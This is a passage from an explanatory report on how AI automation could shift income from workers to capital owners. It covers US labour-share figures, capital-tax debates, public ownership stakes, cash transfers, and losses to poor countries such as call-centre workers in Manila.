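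American workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in wages and benefits between July and September 2026 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. A separate official measure, which compares pay with output, was 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That series began in 1947 and stood at 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*).

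The timing suggests that AI is not the main cause. GDN Online attributes the decades-long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits mostly came before the AI boom. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew 1.7% while hours worked grew only 0.3%. Pay rose 2.6%, which Daco considered flat or slightly negative after inflation.

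Part of the decline in the labour share has little to do with employers. National accounts count as income the rent that homeowners would receive if they let their homes. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that wages and salaries rose by 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while rental income rose by 92%. Payments such as corporate donations and unpaid consumer debts, which the accounts also include, rose by 125%. When these grow faster than wages, the labour share falls even if companies treat their staff as before. Rent is still a cost to tenants, however, and workers who own no home receive none of that income.

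The labour share can stay steady while many workers' pay falls sharply. In the simple case of Jackson and Kanik's model, all income goes to workers, so the labour share stays at 100% even as half of them lose most of their pay to the other half.

### If machines could replace labour generally

Suppose a machine could do an accountant's job, and any other job the accountant could take, for $8,000 a year. Nobody would have much reason to pay the accountant more than that, however well the economy was doing. Lower prices would let the $8,000 buy more, but most of the growth in income would go to the machines' owners.

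*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, predicts extreme inequality if robots can work without people. In the past, workers benefited when rich people accumulated machines. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra capital earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

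Who owned the capital would then determine who was rich. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their savings in a house, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because rich people save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors.

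The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. Reaching 100% would require machines to replace people perfectly at everything, or capital to grow without limit. Investors keep adding capital only while it earns enough to make up for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and for the machines' loss of value. The rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for people also produces better models, which can cut the value of existing AI hardware by 30% in a year. New machines would therefore have to earn about 33% a year, however many already existed. Albrecht finds a capital share of 60% to 80% much easier to imagine.

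Workers can earn more from a smaller share of income, as with the law firm that sold 200 contracts, since 20% of 500 is more than 60% of 100. Whether this happens depends partly on whether people remain essential for some work. Trammell and Patel agree that if people do remain essential, demand for labour could grow so much that its share rises. Jones and Tonetti's weak links therefore matter for wages as well as for growth.

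Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. Albrecht objects that workers would pay much of it. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 20% tax means a machine has to earn 5% before tax. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 4% and 5%, and the people who would have worked with them produce and earn less. Owners couldn't avoid a worldwide tax by moving abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it.

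This objection is strongest for the years when people and machines still work together. If people no longer earned wages, the tax could not lower them, although it would still slow the growth that funds any transfers. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Albrecht cites another economist's point that governments could tax spending or land instead. Trammell added a note to the essay in January 2026 conceding that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue returned equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But he thinks wealth would still end up with a few people, and he is also concerned about their political power.

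### Taxes, ownership stakes and cash

Most governments rely on taxing pay to raise the money they redistribute. If workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of their earnings in tax, the government collects 18% of national income. If their share falls to 20%, the same rate collects 6%, and even a 100% rate would collect at most 20%. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, therefore expect governments to need new taxes just as more people need help.

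Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving first to taxes on consumption, which reach spending from profits as well as from wages. These could include a sales tax on the AI services that people buy for themselves. They would not yet tax the computers that firms use for AI, because that would discourage investment. If AI systems one day used most of the economy's output for their own purposes, consumption taxes would not cover that use, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate for that tax equals the rate at which people prefer income now to income a year later, which they put at around 4% a year.

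Taxing only exceptional profits discourages investment less than taxing all profits. If investors need to earn 8% to build a data centre and it earns 30%, a government can take part of the other 22 points and they will still build it. But some of the high return may be a reward for risk. If nine out of ten AI companies fail, investors need a very large return from the tenth, so taxing it heavily without sharing the losses from the others will discourage investment.

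Atolia and colleagues ask what tax policy workers would choose if they were the majority. In their model, workers own no capital, so they benefit from investment only through wages and transfers. In the long run, workers would tax capital more heavily than labour and pay themselves a partial basic income. While automation was spreading, however, they would lower taxes on capital so that owners would invest faster and wages would grow. Compared with fixed taxes, this policy would improve workers' welfare by only 0.7% and owners' by 21.6%. Atolia and colleagues suggest that this result may help explain why many technology entrepreneurs like the idea of a basic income.

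Public ownership would give people a direct claim on AI companies' profits. Korinek and Lockwood discuss a government fund that invests in AI companies, promises by companies to give away part of any exceptionally large profits, and schemes that give every citizen shares. If a fund owned 10% of AI companies and they made $100 billion a year in profit, its share would be $10 billion, or about $29 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If they made $5 trillion, its share would be about $1,470 each. The payment would be large only if AI were very profitable, which is also when people would be most likely to need it.

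A government that buys a stake in AI companies pays a price that already reflects what investors expect, so it benefits mainly if AI does better than they expect. This is why starting early matters. A government fund might also find it hard to buy into the most valuable companies while they remain private. A company's promise to share its profits costs taxpayers nothing, but it is voluntary.

Cash is the simplest way to pass the money on. Waldenström, an economist at Sweden's Research Institute of Industrial Economics, warns that a universal basic income and very progressive taxes could weaken the incentive to work and slow growth. Recipients in the American cash trial worked modestly less, but the trial did not include the taxes a national scheme would need. Those taxes could do more harm than the payments would, as the example with the 89% rate shows.

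Governments could also pay people only if they work, as supporters of full employment might prefer. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who find that when labour has lost most of its economic value, this requirement is worthwhile only if work has benefits that people do not consider when deciding whether to take a job, such as more social contact or political stability. Otherwise people are better off receiving the money and choosing whether to work.

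### Countries that lose the jobs but not the profits

A government can tax the winners to pay the losers only if it can reach both. Suppose an American company replaces 1,000 call-centre workers in Manila, who earn $6,000 a year each, with AI:

| Who is affected | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The American company, which pays $2,000 per job for AI | +$4 million |
| The AI developer, whose costs are $500 per job | +$1.5 million |
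| The workers, who find other jobs at $3,000 | −$3 million |
| Total | +$2.5 million |

The change passes the compensation test for the world as a whole, but the Philippines loses $3 million in wages and the taxes on them, while both winners pay their taxes in the United States. The American government could tax the winners, but it has little political reason to send the money to the Philippines.

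A country that buys foreign AI for its own use is in a better position. If rural clinics in the Philippines get cheap diagnoses from an American system, the patients gain, and the government can add a sales tax. The size of these gains depends on what the developer charges. Jackson and Kanik cite a model by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton in which a country imports AI from a company powerful enough to set its price. In the model, that price affects adoption, welfare and the pay of displaced workers. If the AI costs almost as much as the staff it replaces, the country loses the jobs and saves very little.

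Trammell and Patel expect a more general loss for poor countries. Over the past 75 years, these countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because imported machines and methods made their plentiful labour much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, investors have less reason to build factories where labour is cheap. Some countries could still attract data centres with cheap energy, as the Gulf states do, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

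Automation would also make it easier for companies to avoid taxes. A tax haven today has too few workers to host much real production, but robot factories could operate almost anywhere. Owners could also move their capital faster by choosing where to put new investment. Trammell and Patel calculate that if two countries started with equal capital and returns were 5% a year, the one with lower taxes would have twice as much as the other after around a decade. If returns were 100% a year, this would take a year.

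Countries could agree on a minimum tax, but a haven that attracted enough robot factories might grow too powerful for others to punish. Even a successful agreement would only protect each country's own revenue, so call-centre workers in Manila would receive nothing unless the countries that collected the tax also agreed to share it.
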